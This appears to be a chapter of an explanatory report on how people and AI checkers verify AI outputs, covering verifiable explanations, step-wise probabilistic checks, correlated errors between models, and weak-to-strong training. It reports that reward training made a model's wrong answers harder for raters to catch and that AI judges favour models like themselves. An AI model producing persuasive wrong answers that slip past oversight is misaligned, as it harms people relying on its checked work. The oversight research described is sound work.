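Some of an AI reviewer's comments take only seconds to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), one scientist credited an AI reviewer with noticing that a paper's numbers were in the wrong order, which made one of them physiologically impossible. But *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* found that AI reviewers concentrate on concrete technical problems, while people raise more abstract concerns. A person who checks only the AI's comments may neglect the broader questions.

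### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. In their example, an AI says that a maze has a way out, and the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also draws the path, the person can trace it to check that it doesn't cross a wall. Tracing the path can confirm that the maze has an exit, but a bad path does not prove that it has none.

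Most explanations in such research show which factors influenced the AI's answer, such as highlighted words in a product review, but not whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental results and looked for cases where a person and an AI together outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone. All five results with verifiable explanations met this standard. Three of the other 24 also met it, but in those three the AI's answers and confidence scores had been enough without explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so later experiments are a fairer test of the pattern.

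*Human-AI Complementarity* reports a study in which people judged the accuracy of 280 sentences on which a fact-checking AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent, and did not make them less accurate when the AI's verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy more when the verdict was right, but lowered it when the verdict was wrong. In a later round with more experienced raters, the quotations did not significantly improve accuracy, and showing the reasoning, verdict and confidence score together reduced it.

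*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people checked answers that an AI had extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. People who saw three relevant passages were about as accurate as people who had the whole article, and faster. People who saw an AI's explanation were also faster but missed more errors. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, and an AI told to look for faults might have done better.

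A written justification can fail to help a reviewer judge an answer, even when it contains the whole argument. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to mathematics problems. They were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the AI's working. In larger tests with AI raters, rewording the justifications or adding expressions of confidence did not help. The raters did better on factual questions when the researchers added information from an outside fact-check, and on mathematics when the researchers compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies.

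Overall, these results support Fok and Weld. For the closed town, they suggest that the AI should show the analyst the part of the image it labeled as a broken roof, preferably beside an image of the same roof before the war. This would be more useful than a paragraph about typical blast damage, although neither would expose an evidence error.

### Checking a claim in parts

Some claims are too long to verify all at once. In the model that Zhang and colleagues propose, a person puts a claim through a series of small checks, rejects it at the first failure and accepts it after enough passes. Two bounds describe each check:

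- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person carries it out correctly, so the person goes wrong at most 1 − c of the time.

The check therefore exposes a false claim with probability at least c(1 − q). The probability that a false claim passes n checks is at most

[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

Suppose an AI multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims the result is C. The person can check this without redoing the multiplication by picking a random column of zeros and ones, multiplying it by B and then by A, and comparing the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so q is 1/2. The person picks a new column for each check.

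| Checks | False claim accepted, at most (c = 99%) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 99%) | False claim accepted, at most (c = 90%) | True claim accepted, at least (c = 90%) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50.5% | 99% | 55% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.9% | 97% | 16.6% | 73% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 95% | 5.0% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90% | 0.3% | 35% |

The figures for true claims assume that the AI always supplies what the human reviewer asks for and that any mistake by the reviewer could lead to a rejection. Under those assumptions, a careless reviewer who runs ten checks will rarely accept a false claim but may reject most true ones.

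In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, five small checks limit false acceptance to 3.3 per cent. Redoing the whole multiplication limits it only to 6.2 per cent, because they assume people are more likely to slip in a long calculation. They assumed these reliability figures and tested no human reviewers. They also cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

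Small checks are also inefficient when each covers little of the claim. For a schedule with 100 requirements and a reviewer who is 90 per cent reliable, it would take 332 random checks to bring the limit on false acceptance down to 5 per cent, so going through the list once would be quicker.

### When repetition stops helping

The bound q must hold for every false claim, whatever happened in earlier checks, and not just on average. Suppose two kinds of check each miss half of all false claims, so that a single round of testing would give them the same score. The first has an independent 50 per cent chance of missing each false claim every time, as with the random columns, so five checks let through about 3 per cent. The second always catches the same half, so the other half get through however often the person repeats it.

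Asking the same AI again can be as futile as looking again at a misleading satellite image. Litvak ran each of the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, although he did not vary the setting that controls how random their answers are. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) cites research in which models that reviewed their own reasoning without outside help often made it worse. It also cites research which found that models had trouble locating logical mistakes but reliably corrected them once told where they were.

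### How often models share mistakes

A second model may have different blind spots from the first, but the overlap is large. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Independent people would also agree more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

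Models from the same developer shared more mistakes, but the difference was only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different developers. A model acting as judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from its own developer.

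*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that adjusts for their accuracy. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), but defines observed agreement (p₀) and expected agreement (pₑ) differently.

For each question, the observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own stated probabilities. The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If their average probabilities for the right answer are a₁ and a₂, and each question has k options, it is

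a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with full confidence, and each gets 80 right. Independent models would agree on about 65 questions. If these two are both right on 70 questions and give the same wrong answer on five, they agree on 75. Their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues used nine models to judge the answers of 39 others. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. They also compared models from different developers, 130 in all, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. These models are now old, and the tests used multiple-choice questions, but the trend is a reason to expect strong models to share mistakes.

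The tests with planted errors may seem to contradict this, because pooling several models caught many more errors than the best one did. But partial overlap produces both results. If the misses of Litvak's 11 systems had been independent, all of them would have missed the same error about once in 6,500. They did so seven times in 100. (Some were versions of the same model, which accounts for part of the overlap.)

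### Choosing a second model

An AI checker from a different developer may still make many of the same errors as the system it checks. Ghanem points out that models from different vendors often learn from the same public data, and may use the same tools and instructions. He also cites two 2026 studies in which AI coding agents wrote separate programs to the same specification. The programs shared many failures, as did programs written by people in an earlier experiment.

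Different training data should help more, but buyers can seldom find out what data a model was trained on. A more practical approach is to test candidates on cases with known answers and see which of the first model's mistakes each one catches. The most accurate candidate may not catch the most. Suppose the first model mislabels 100 of 1,000 houses. One checker mislabels 60 houses, including 50 of those 100, so it catches 50 of the first model's mistakes. Another mislabels 100 houses, but only 20 of the same ones, so it catches 80.

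| | Houses on which it disagrees with the first AI | First AI's errors among them |
|---|---:|---:|
| More accurate checker | 60 | 50 |
| Less similar checker | 160 | 80 |

An agency should choose the second checker if it has the capacity for 160 closer looks. The first is better if the agency has the capacity for only 60, or must choose a final label without further checks.

If the known answers came from analysts who looked at the same kind of image, this test will miss evidence errors, because both models will be marked correct when they repeat the analysts' mistakes.

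A checker that uses another sensor can catch some of these errors. Radar, for example, can detect that a building has collapsed beneath an intact roof. The equivalent for software is to run the program or check it with a tool that applies fixed rules. Ghanem argues that, for the kinds of fault they cover, such tools do not share a language model's blind spots.

### From checkable cases to hard ones

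Developers cannot supply right answers for tasks that nobody can check. One hope is that a model trained on easier, checkable cases will apply what it has learned to harder ones.

OpenAI trained its critic mostly on planted bugs, whose locations were known, but the critic also found unplanted bugs and problems in answers that contained no code. This is somewhat encouraging, though people could still verify those problems once the critic had pointed them out.

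Goel and colleagues repeated a related experiment, known as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a larger model is trained on a small model's imperfect labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, this training raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1 to 82.5 per cent, above the small models' 79.2 per cent. Training on correct labels raised it to 86.3 per cent. The larger models improved more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the small models' mistakes. The results show that a model can become more accurate than the one that labelled its training data, but the researchers had the correct answers throughout and did not train the models on easy cases and test them on harder ones.

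Training can also make a model's mistakes look better. Zhu and colleagues tested one model before and after a training stage that rewards the answers raters prefer. They looked at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that AI raters had accepted without seeing the working. Once the raters saw the working, they caught 71.7 per cent of such answers from the model before this stage and 60.2 per cent after it.

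A checker that does well on one set of questions may fail on a harder one. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model about its answers to difficult science questions. It accepted 15 per cent of wrong answers and 67 per cent of right ones without any change. On a harder exam, it accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers and 25 per cent of right ones. But a stronger pair of models did much better than chance on that exam, accepting 37 per cent of wrong answers and 73 per cent of right ones.

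For damage maps, the checkable cases are towns that inspectors have reached. A model trained on their findings might learn that a certain pattern of debris beside a sound roof often means a gutted interior. Some apparent evidence errors would then be reclassified as reading errors, because the image contained a clue that analysts had missed. But the pattern might depend on local building methods or weapons, and the Syrian damage model described earlier did little better than chance in Raqqa when trained only on Aleppo. An agency could leave one inspected town, as unlike the others as possible, out of the training data and test the model there before using it on a town that nobody can enter.
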